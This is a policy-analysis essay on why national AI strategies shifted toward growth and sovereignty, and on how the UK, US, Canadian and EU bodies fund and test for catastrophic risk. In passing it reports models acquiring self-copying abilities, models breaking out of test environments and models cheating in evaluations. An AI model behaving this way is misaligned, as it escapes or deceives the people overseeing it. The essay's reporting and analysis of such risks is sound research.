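The United States, Britain, Canada, the EU and four Asian governments have very different politics, but their AI plans all moved towards growth and national capability within about two years. The evidence that helps explain why comes from studies that compare many texts, public comments on the White House's Action Plan, and what the plans' drafters have written. It is easier to rule causes out with this evidence than to prove them, because researchers have mostly counted words and topics and seldom traced who added them.

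### Studies of many strategies

Governments wanted to lead in AI before the plans that made this ambition prominent. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* found the goal of becoming an AI leader in 59 of 74 national strategies, and the goal appeared consistently from 2017 onwards. Ethical use of AI was a principle in 68 of the strategies, while human rights were a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. So most governments had wanted both ethics and leadership all along, as the early documents also suggest.

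The method could not have detected a change in how much of a strategy each item took up, though, because the researchers marked items only as present or absent. A strategy with one sentence on ethics gets the same mark as one with a long chapter. Only five of the 74 strategies date from 2025, and the study leaves out 11 that were not in English. The researchers suggest that future work add codes for computing power, national control of data and AI safety, which newer strategies stress. They did not investigate why governments adopted their goals.

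Another coded comparison, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), found national security in 45% of strategies, more than twice the share in the larger study. The samples differ, and the definitions probably do too, since one coder may count a sentence on cyber defence as a security goal and another may not. The comparison also scored how intensely each strategy pursued each objective. Ethical AI was a common objective but often scored low, which is some evidence that the older ethical language had little substance even before it was removed.

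Sovereignty is harder to count because governments mean different things by it. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring the share of a country's AI computing and the share of its frontier models that come from its own sources. They compare AI to air power, where a country that buys its aircraft abroad always depends on the seller. Their model is conceptual, and they did not analyse any government's wording. They also assume that AI will lead to strategic competition, so the model is not evidence that governments were right to expect it.

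### Senators and executives

Race language was common in Washington well before Trump returned to office. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach coded about 15 hours of testimony for recurring ideas and found three that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up:

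- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building a technology that carries American values, in competition with China.

A vice president of the chip company Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

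Leach argues that these ideas served the industry, which supplied ten of the 16 witnesses she categorises (elsewhere she puts the total at 21). Her examples show that senators and executives used similar language, but not that the senators learned it from the executives. Coons could have got his worry about China from many other sources. When Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", Leach reads this as a belief in technological inevitability, but he may have been making an ordinary political forecast.

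Witnesses at the hearings also raised concerns about catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, both testified. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and asked for a government agency to license the most powerful models. In 2023, politicians and executives could talk about racing China and about disaster on the same day. Concern about disaster later faded from the plans, and that change needs explaining.

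The wording may have changed partly because technology leaders changed their own message. Héctor Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* examines 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, coded sentence by sentence for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. One score subtracts the material against this outlook from the material in favour of it. Another gives the smaller amount as a percentage of the larger, to show how one-sided a text is. After ChatGPT's release, the executives' views moved further apart and, on the whole, became more trusting of technology. A common tactic was to admit a risk and then offer more technology as the remedy.

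The study covers only fourteen texts over eight years, so one new author with strong views could move the average. Pérez-Urbina also declines to say how the texts affected their readers. The study is therefore evidence about the industry's mood, but linking that mood to government plans requires other evidence.

### What 10,068 comments asked for

The White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan on 6 February 2025, accepted them until 15 March and published 10,068 responses in April. It had already stated the Plan's aims, which according to NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, were to enhance American "AI dominance" and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies.

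Most responses to the consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan concerned copyright, which the plan does not mention. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the responses and reported in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that about 93% came from individuals. Around 95% of those individual responses concerned copyright, and many were about the effect on artists. Over 90% of the individual responses were very short and hostile to AI.

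The think tank then extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. Of these, 1,129 were about infrastructure and 605 were about gathering evidence of AI's risks, for example through standard tests, incident reports or a well-funded AI Safety Institute. So the White House had plenty of safety proposals to choose from, but few came from the companies building the most powerful models. Those companies tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

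Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They had a language model assign each comment to one or two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate", and read 45 of the comments closely. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry, with Anthropic the main exception. Investors were among those most in favour of speed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked officials to spare developers "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear".

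Their totals should be treated with more caution than their quotations. When they tried two language models on the same comments, the models agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85% of the time. They also instructed the model to label the author of any comment stressing American leadership in a global contest a "national security hawk", even if the comment discussed managing risks, so a company that cared about both could easily be labelled a hawk. The "civil society" group of 9,318 comments includes submissions from trade associations, large companies such as JPMorgan Chase, and private citizens.

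Who answers a consultation also depends on how the government runs it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes an Australian consultation in which individuals sent only 36% of the responses and firms about 24%. The American comments came from those motivated to write in the spring of 2025, so they don't measure public opinion.

### Requests beside the Plan

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the comments with the finished Plan using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They concluded that the Plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, while individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives are less visible.

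That finding is plausible, but two texts can cover the same topic and take different positions. A company that wants Congress to override state AI laws will use many of the same words as a campaigner who wants to keep those laws. Individual passages are more informative, so the table sets five requests beside the nearest part of the Plan. Carvão and colleagues quote or describe all of the requests except Google's, which comes from a round-up of submissions by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

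| Request, March 2025 | Nearest part of the Plan, July 2025 | Other possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: override state laws, to avoid a "patchwork of regulations" | Weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money | Meta and several investors asked for the same; the House passed a moratorium on state laws in May |
| Google: governments should not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development | American diplomats oppose "burdensome regulations" abroad | Vance had made the case in Paris a month before Google wrote |
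| Meta: open-source AI is "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership" | A "supportive environment" for open models | Biden's Commerce Department had advised against restricting them in 2024 |
| Anthropic: keep the AI Safety Institute and require tests for serious security risks | The renamed institute evaluates models "in partnership with" developers; no requirement | Biden's order covered most of the same dangers |
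| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights: enforceable audits for bias | Only ideological bias | Trump's January order had already objected to it |

The first three requests match the Plan well, the fourth matches in part and the last hardly at all. For each request, the third column shows how officials could have reached the same position without reading the submission, which gives reason to doubt the critics' charge that companies wrote the Plan.

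Sometimes companies may instead have borrowed the government's wording. Anthropic (2025) opened its submission by supporting action to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Trump had made "global AI dominance" official policy six weeks earlier, and a company that wants the government to listen will naturally use its vocabulary. All three leading developers did so to some extent. Tech Brew (2025) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their proposals in terms of national security, and that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages.

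OpenAI's request had also changed. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, but in March 2025 his company proposed that the government work with developers on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company may have changed its mind, seen that licences had no chance under Trump, or never much wanted them, and its submission doesn't show which.

The Plan omits several things that companies wanted. OpenAI and Google asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted work, but the White House left the subject out. Organisations commonly asked for immigration reform to attract AI specialists, but the Plan does not mention visas. Anthropic welcomed the Plan but still wanted stricter export controls and standards for transparency in AI development. IAPP found, however, that the White House went further on data centre permits than commenters had suggested.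 Companies evidently had the most success where their requests matched what the administration already believed.

#### How much a match proves

Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with ordinary regulations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule's match with one group's wishes does not establish "capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. It also describes a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments to protect a decision in court. The White House did not have that reason to respond to comments on the Action Plan, because the Plan is not a regulation.

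Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. Earlier researchers had warned that companies might gain control of decisions by overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, and comparatively little research or law.

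Companies are therefore unlikely to win through public comments by offering better information. They can still influence officials by meeting them privately, testifying in Congress and speaking to the press, and an official who already agrees with a company doesn't need its evidence. The study excluded comments of under two pages, so it describes the people and organisations with time to write at length.

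### What the drafters have written

Dean Ball, the Plan's main staff author at the White House, published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) three months before the Plan. He opposed a central AI regulator because powerful AI companies might come to control it, even without corruption. It would also face pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and the media, who could use its powers to protect themselves from competition. He proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models.

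This is an argument about who should control AI, and it does not depend on AI being safe. In October 2024 Ball co-wrote a Time article with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who considers human extinction a serious possibility. They disagreed about much, but both wanted more transparency from frontier developers, including published risk assessments and whistleblower protections. Ball, the Plan's main staff author, had therefore thought about catastrophic risk and still preferred light rules.

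The Plan has neither the certifying bodies nor the transparency duties that Ball proposed. The safety accord that Trump signed with six companies in September 2026 comes closer to his scheme because it includes outside auditors. Three presidential advisers signed the Plan, and many agencies had an interest in it, so a staff author's opinions were only one influence on it.

Matt Clifford, who wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, gave one of the starker warnings of 2023 when he told TalkTV that June that models expected within two years could create threats that would "kill many humans", through biological weapons or cyberattacks. He later complained that the headlines had exaggerated his view. Eighteen months after the interview, he wrote in the plan that the risks of investing too little were much greater than those of doing too much.

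Clifford may have changed his mind, but he could have written the same plan without doing so, because ministers had promised to deal with AI's dangers separately. Anyone reading only the plan would think he had hardly considered weapons made with AI. What officials leave out of a plan is therefore not reliable evidence of what they believe.

Both men's writings from before their plans came out are more useful than later recollections would be, because the men did not yet know how people would receive the plans. But these writings do not show who asked for a word to be added or removed. Britain has no published equivalent of the 10,068 American comments to compare with the text.

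### The race argument and its critics

The reason that governments themselves give most often is competition. Its advocates argue roughly as follows:

1. The most capable AI will bring large military and economic advantages.
2. Rivals will build it whether or not one's own country holds back.
3. Rules cost developers time and money, so a country with heavier rules falls behind.
4. A country that falls behind becomes less secure, and others decide how the world uses the technology.

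On this view caution is dangerous, because if a democracy slows down to make its AI safer, a government that may care less about safety or freedom will build powerful AI instead. OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In the version of the argument for smaller countries, which cannot expect to win, the aim is to have enough of a stake to be consulted. Clifford made that case for Britain.

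The second step is the strongest, because no country can stop AI development alone and a rule that binds only American companies does not restrain Chinese ones. Whether the third step holds depends on the rule. A ban on training large models would slow a company down, but requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers would not burden AI developers.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that AI matters for national security and asks whether dropping safety rules improves that security. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

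The first assumption is that a faster country gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads quickly because it is software, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up permanent protections for an advantage that lasts a few months. The second assumption is that rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He cites research showing that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and that some rules encouraged cleaner technology.

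The third assumption is that speed without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks it makes a country less secure, and that the dangers grow over time. In the near term, weak rules leave a country open to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term, they help small groups obtain biological weapons. In the long term, competitors rush to deploy systems that nobody can control.

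Abiri's evidence is uneven. Scores on public tests are a poor measure of a strategic lead, which also depends on how many chips a country has and how widely its armed forces and companies use AI. Supporters of the race can accept that models spread quickly and still point to American export controls on chips as an attempt to make the lead last. The environmental comparison is encouraging, but a car maker does not usually face a rival whose product might improve itself. Abiri also makes some of his opponents sound more extreme than they are. The White House, for example, called for dominance but also kept evaluations for weapons risks in its Plan and proposed stricter screening of DNA orders.

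Much of the dispute is over how valuable a short lead would be. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the American ones. If AI improves steadily, a lead of a few months matters little, and Abiri is right that it isn't worth the lost safeguards. That lead could become decisive if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI. But such rapid progress would also make it harder to notice and correct a dangerous system, so winning and caution would both matter more.

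The two sides disagree most about the source of the worst danger. Advocates of racing treat AI as a tool that obeys its owner, so their main question is who will own it. To those who think the builders may lose control of the system, a country could win the race and suffer the same disaster as the loser. Advocates of racing seldom reply to this directly. The White House's Plan, for example, says engineers cannot reliably predict what their models will do, but presents this as an obstacle to military use.

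Abiri's title also blurs two problems. "The only way to win this game is not to play" is good advice for the first but an incomplete answer to the second. In the first, deregulation harms the country that does it whatever others do, so a government can fix its mistake alone. This seems true of weakening protections against cyberattack or home-grown bioterrorism. In the second, each country would be safer if every country had rules but worse off if it alone had them, so governments need an agreement they can check. Loss of control is closer to the second problem, since a careful country would still be exposed to a careless one's system.

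### Which causes fit the dates

No single cause explains all eight cases. Most likely, weak growth and fear of falling behind were already turning several governments towards industrial policy in 2024, and Trump's election then made the American version hostile to safety language. Companies influenced particular proposals, and dependence on American suppliers explains much of the talk of sovereignty in other countries.

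A change of government best explains the new wording in the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, before any consultation or study. It explains much less elsewhere. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it wrote the AI Continent Action Plan, and China's leadership did not change. In Britain, the new Labour government had promised stronger rules on frontier AI than its predecessor, so the change of party should have moved the wording toward regulation.

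Weak growth is a plausible explanation for the new wording in Britain and the EU. Starmer's government commissioned Clifford's plan in July 2024, about three weeks after Labour won an election with growth as its main promise. That September, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, told the Commission in a report on competitiveness that Europe was falling behind in productivity largely because it was weak in digital technology. Both came before Trump returned to office. But the American economy grew by nearly 3% in 2024 and India's by far more, so weak growth cannot explain the change everywhere.

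Rivalry with China has been in these documents since 2017, so its presence alone cannot explain the change in wording, although the rivalry did become more intense. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later because R1 seemed to rival leading American models at much lower cost. The release came a week after Clifford's plan and on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so it caused neither. It could have influenced later documents. OpenAI's March submission cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrow, and the European and American plans followed in April and July. DeepSeek probably strengthened an argument that governments had already accepted.

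The influence of lobbying is difficult to measure. Companies and governments were already cooperating closely on AI strategy before 2025. Tran's review of sovereignty research cites a 2021 study in which public and private actors jointly set the priorities of national strategies. The comments on the American Plan suggest that companies could get more of what the administration already favoured, such as relief from state laws, than of what divided its supporters, such as visas. The comments do not explain why the administration favoured those things.

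Dependence on American suppliers explains the rise of sovereignty language better than the decline of safety language, because a government can want both its own models and strict safety rules, as the EU does. This explanation cannot apply to the United States. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models made European and Canadian officials' fears more concrete, but they had already been preparing their policies for months.

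The remaining explanation for the new wording is doubt about catastrophic risk. Some influential people did have such doubts. In August 2025, for example, David Sacks, who had signed the Plan, wrote that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no single model had moved far ahead of the rest. But general disbelief would not have produced the Plan's measures on biological weapons, and cyber risk rose quickly on the American agenda in 2026 after Claude Mythos Preview demonstrated the danger.

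Officials seem to have asked for a kind of proof that tests can provide in advance for the risks from weapons and hacking, but mostly cannot for loss of control. By September 2026 companies had reported models breaking out of test environments, and the accord signed that month covered such behaviour in a limited way. This fits an administration that responds to incidents and discounts theoretical arguments, but it also fits one that always took the danger seriously and found it politically awkward to mention.

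## Money and institutions: what governments did about catastrophic risk

If officials mostly respond to dangers that tests can demonstrate, the people who run the tests matter a lot. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The British institute then gained money and staff and kept studying loss of control. The American one still tests models, but its regular budget has not grown in three years, it now publishes less, and the White House has built closer ties with it.

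### Britain: a new name and a larger budget

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast advances in AI. The institute planned tests in four areas: abilities useful for weapons or cyberattacks, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. Kyle's main examples all involved people misusing AI, so readers of the announcement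 could have expected work on loss of control to fade.

It grew instead. Summarising the institute's research agenda that May, the trade association techUK (2025) described alignment as "a critical focus area", along with methods that let people monitor AI systems and step in as the systems act more independently. Later that year the institute launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants and computing time to outside researchers. In the government's announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that highly capable systems with the wrong aims "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

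The institute also tests for such behaviour, including whether models can complete the steps needed to copy themselves to another computer, such as obtaining computing power and moving their own weights. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on these steps had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests are simplified, and a model that passes most of them could still fail to escape from a real laboratory. But no other government had published a measurement of this kind over several years, and the institute did so even though its new name suggested that it had moved on to crime and terrorism.

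The institute's funding also rose. At the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, ministers gave it £240 million for model testing, basic safety research and "societal resilience", according to the UK government. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Ministers had set up a team modelled on commercial search firms to recruit them.

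Some of the wider research money comes from the companies whose models the institute tests. Funding for the Alignment Project had passed £27 million by the New Delhi summit in February 2026, including a new £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The grants go to outside researchers, not the institute's testers, which limits the conflict of interest. Still, a government that calls alignment research urgent might be expected to fund more of it itself.

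The institute is not independent of ministers either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treats these links as a source of influence, and they probably are. They would also make it easier for a prime minister to ask for a finding to be softened. The institute's protection in practice is that other people can see its work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents with new models that list weaknesses the institute found.

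### The United States: three names in three years

The US AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside NIST, began with a remit covering national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced plans to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). After Trump's September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

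A few days before the first change, Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He meant the centre to be a service that companies use by choice. Its first task today is to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and research.

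Its remit now covers national security and little else. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre is also to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, compare American and foreign models, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last duty is odd for a testing body, because test results can be the best argument for regulation.

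The list does not mention loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for it, but hacking and weapons fit the word "demonstrable" better because they are easier to test. Testers can still look for smaller warning signs of loss of control, and the centre does some of this under other headings. It has published research on models that cheat in evaluations, and a document of key practices for handling incidents during training and testing, the stages at which several models had recently misbehaved.

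#### Agreements and evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Trump's officials kept the agreements but renegotiated them to match the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, so at least five leading developers now have agreements.

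All the agreements are voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testing these versions matters because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them, which someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards might extract. Testers from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

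These 40 evaluations can't be compared directly with the 30 models that the British institute had tested by January, because one model may go through several evaluations. NIST also did not break down the total by type of danger or by company. The total does show that testing continued after the name change, and probably increased.

The centre did this with very little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times the centre's.

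Almost everyone who has spoken about the budget in Congress wants it larger. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people with the right skills earn far more in industry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. He thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that sum. House budget rules had capped the amount, according to Transformer.

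#### Directors and decisions

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has been acting director since.

The centre also had little say in the largest decision of the year. In June the Commerce Department imposed licence rules that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. The centre appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and the centre again played little part. The government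 can therefore hold back a model through export law or pressure, even though neither the June order nor the September accord provides for it, but it had no procedure for taking its own testers' findings into account.

### What the American centre still publishes

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American public has since received much less information about such tests.

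On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put Trump's new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Concern that models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons was reportedly part of the background. There is a serious argument for secrecy, since attackers could use a detailed account of what a model can do for them.

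It did not persuade everyone in Trump's party. Budd (2026), a senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios later that month. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role, but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", partly because the centre had warned American companies in its reports about security flaws in Chinese models.

The pause was only partial. On 17 July the agency released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers judged it roughly level with an American model released six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, and they allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Users who run the model on their own machines can also bypass the safeguards. That month the centre also published a test,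 conducted jointly with the British institute, of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Guidance on methods has also continued. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps a person do something they could not otherwise do, such as make a weapon. In October the company Scale published a benchmark on chemistry risks, made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

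The centre still publishes its testing methods and its findings on Chinese models, but there is no sign of recent reports on American models, which are the most capable in the world and the ones Americans mostly use. Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had told the centre to study and, as appropriate, publish its findings on.

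Officials have been just as guarded about the testing scheme in the June order. After a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records, they reached an agreement with it but then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

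Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account a month earlier from The Information, which cited a White House official. According to that account, three senior people from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months before. The accounts differ on whether people were changing offices or only reporting lines, but both put the centre under the direct influence of the president's staff.

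Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that staff closer to Trump would have more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June lend the second view some support, because the centre had little influence from within the Commerce Department. But Kratsios and Cairncross work for a president who wants American companies to win a race, and Cairncross had already told the centre to stop publishing. A tester in that position can warn the president privately, but it probably could not warn the public about an American model.

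Andy Burnham made a similar change in Britain in July, when he put the institute under a taskforce that answers to him. The arrangement looks less worrying there, mainly because the institute still publishes findings about named American models and ministers have no domestic AI company as large as the American ones to protect, though neither safeguard is written into law.

### Canada and the EU AI Office

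Canada's AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same initials as the renamed American centre) started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It mostly funds research and has no agreements with developers on the American scale. As a partner in Britain's Alignment Project, it helps pay for work on loss of control.

The AI Act gives the EU AI Office legal powers over developers that the British, American and Canadian institutes lack. The office had more than 125 staff by 2025, though only some of them work on safety, and it has had to buy in much of its technical expertise. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating models, including one on loss of control. The office sits in the same part of the Commission that promotes AI factories and AI adoption, so its independence is also open to question, although its legal duty to supervise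 makes it harder to ignore problems.

### Money for compute and money for safety

The table compares public money for computing and related infrastructure with public money for testing and research on AI safety. The rows don't measure quite the same things, which affects any comparison between countries.

| | Compute and infrastructure | Safety testing and research | Is the money new? |
|---|---|---|---|
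| UK | £2 billion, to 2030 | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review; period not stated, probably about four years | Partly. The compute total appears to include £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer, a revival of a project Labour had shelved in 2024. The safety money enlarges an existing budget |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years from 2024–25 | C$50 million over five years from 2024–25 | Both new in the 2024 budget. Of C$926 million for AI infrastructure in the 2025 budget, C$800 million was money already set aside |
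| EU | About €10 billion from the EU and member states, 2021–2027 | About €9 million in contracts offered in 2025; staff of the AI Office not included | Compute money comes largely from existing programmes |
| US | No single total. One Commerce Department announcement offered $874 million in incentives to chip companies | $10 million a year, fiscal 2024 to 2026, plus a $10 million loan over two years | The incentives come from a 2022 law; the yearly safety budget is unchanged |

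Britain has the best figures for a comparison. Its £2 billion for computing is about 8.3 times the £240 million for the institute.

Comparing the British institute's £240 million with the computing money assumes that both sums cover the same period, which they probably don't. The Associated Press wrote that the American centre's $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies some $80 million, or £60 million at about $1.33 to the pound. At that rate £240 million would last four years. Transformer's comparison, almost six times $15 million, implies a little under £68 million a year, so the money would last about three and a half years. If the computing money covers five years, it comes to £400 million a year, between about 6 and 7 times the institute's yearly budget.

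The ratio of computing to safety spending also depends on what counts as safety. The budget plans of October 2026 included £295 million for defence against biological threats and cyberattack. Adding that to the institute's £240 million lowers the ratio from 8.3 to 3.7. Adding the £1.1 billion Hardware Plan to the computing side then raises it to 5.8, assuming none of that money overlaps with the £2 billion. Each of these choices is defensible, so campaigners on either side could choose the figure that supports their case.

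There are deeper problems with reading such ratios as a measure of how much a government cares:

- Data centres cost more than research. A government that valued both equally would still spend far more on chips and electricity than on salaries for a hundred scientists.
- Some computing money is also safety money. British safety researchers use the public supercomputers, and a test of a large model needs a lot of computing.
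- Private money is missing from both sides. British ministers credit their AI Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment, fourteen times the public computing budget, while developers do much of the world's safety research at their own expense.
- The EU's ratio would come out at more than a thousand to one, although the EU has the strictest rules on frontier models. A law makes companies pay for safety work that never appears in a public budget.

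Comparing the institute's budget with other research spending avoids the first problem. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year, six to seven times the institute's likely budget. Some UKRI projects will concern safety, so the true gap is smaller.

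The trend in one institution's spending is more informative than any of these ratios. Britain spent more on its institute after changing its name. American spending stayed flat while models became good enough at hacking to alarm the president. A flat budget covers less of the work each year because of inflation and because there are more and stronger models to test.

### Have governments carried out the plans' safety actions?

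About ten of the 90 actions in the American Plan come under its headings on evaluating frontier models, biosecurity, and interpretability and control. The table groups them by subject.

| Action in the 2025 Plan | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test American frontier models for national security risks | Under way: agreements with at least five developers, and more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
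| Test adversaries' models | Under way: published assessments of several Chinese models |
| Build and update evaluations | Partly done: the chemistry benchmark and the draft on uplift |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Mixed: a strong technical team, but two directors gone within four months |
| Tighten screening of DNA orders and share data on customers | Unclear: officials missed a 2025 deadline for a revised screening framework |
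| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Unclear |

Three of the six groups show real activity, and all three are about testing. NIST has added to them with a platform that grades models in selected areas on reserved data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Reserving the data keeps developers from training their models on the test questions. The White House worked against its own Plan on recruitment when it removed Burns.

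The two unclear rows matter more for catastrophic risk because they cover man-made pathogens and, indirectly, loss of control. Some of that work may be happening in secret, particularly at DARPA, but a government that had finished either item would have good reason to announce it.

The British record is easier to follow because ministers keep a public dashboard. Matt Clifford made two recommendations that were mainly about safety, and both have moved forward. The institute has grown, as he asked. To support methods for checking that AI systems work as claimed, ministers have published a roadmap, opened a centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and set up an £11 million fund, which was due to take its first applications in spring 2026.

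Ministers have not yet kept the two promises they added themselves, a frontier AI law and a statutory basis for the institute. They could hire researchers and pay for tests with only a budget, but they needed a bill to impose duties on companies, as the missing measures would have done.
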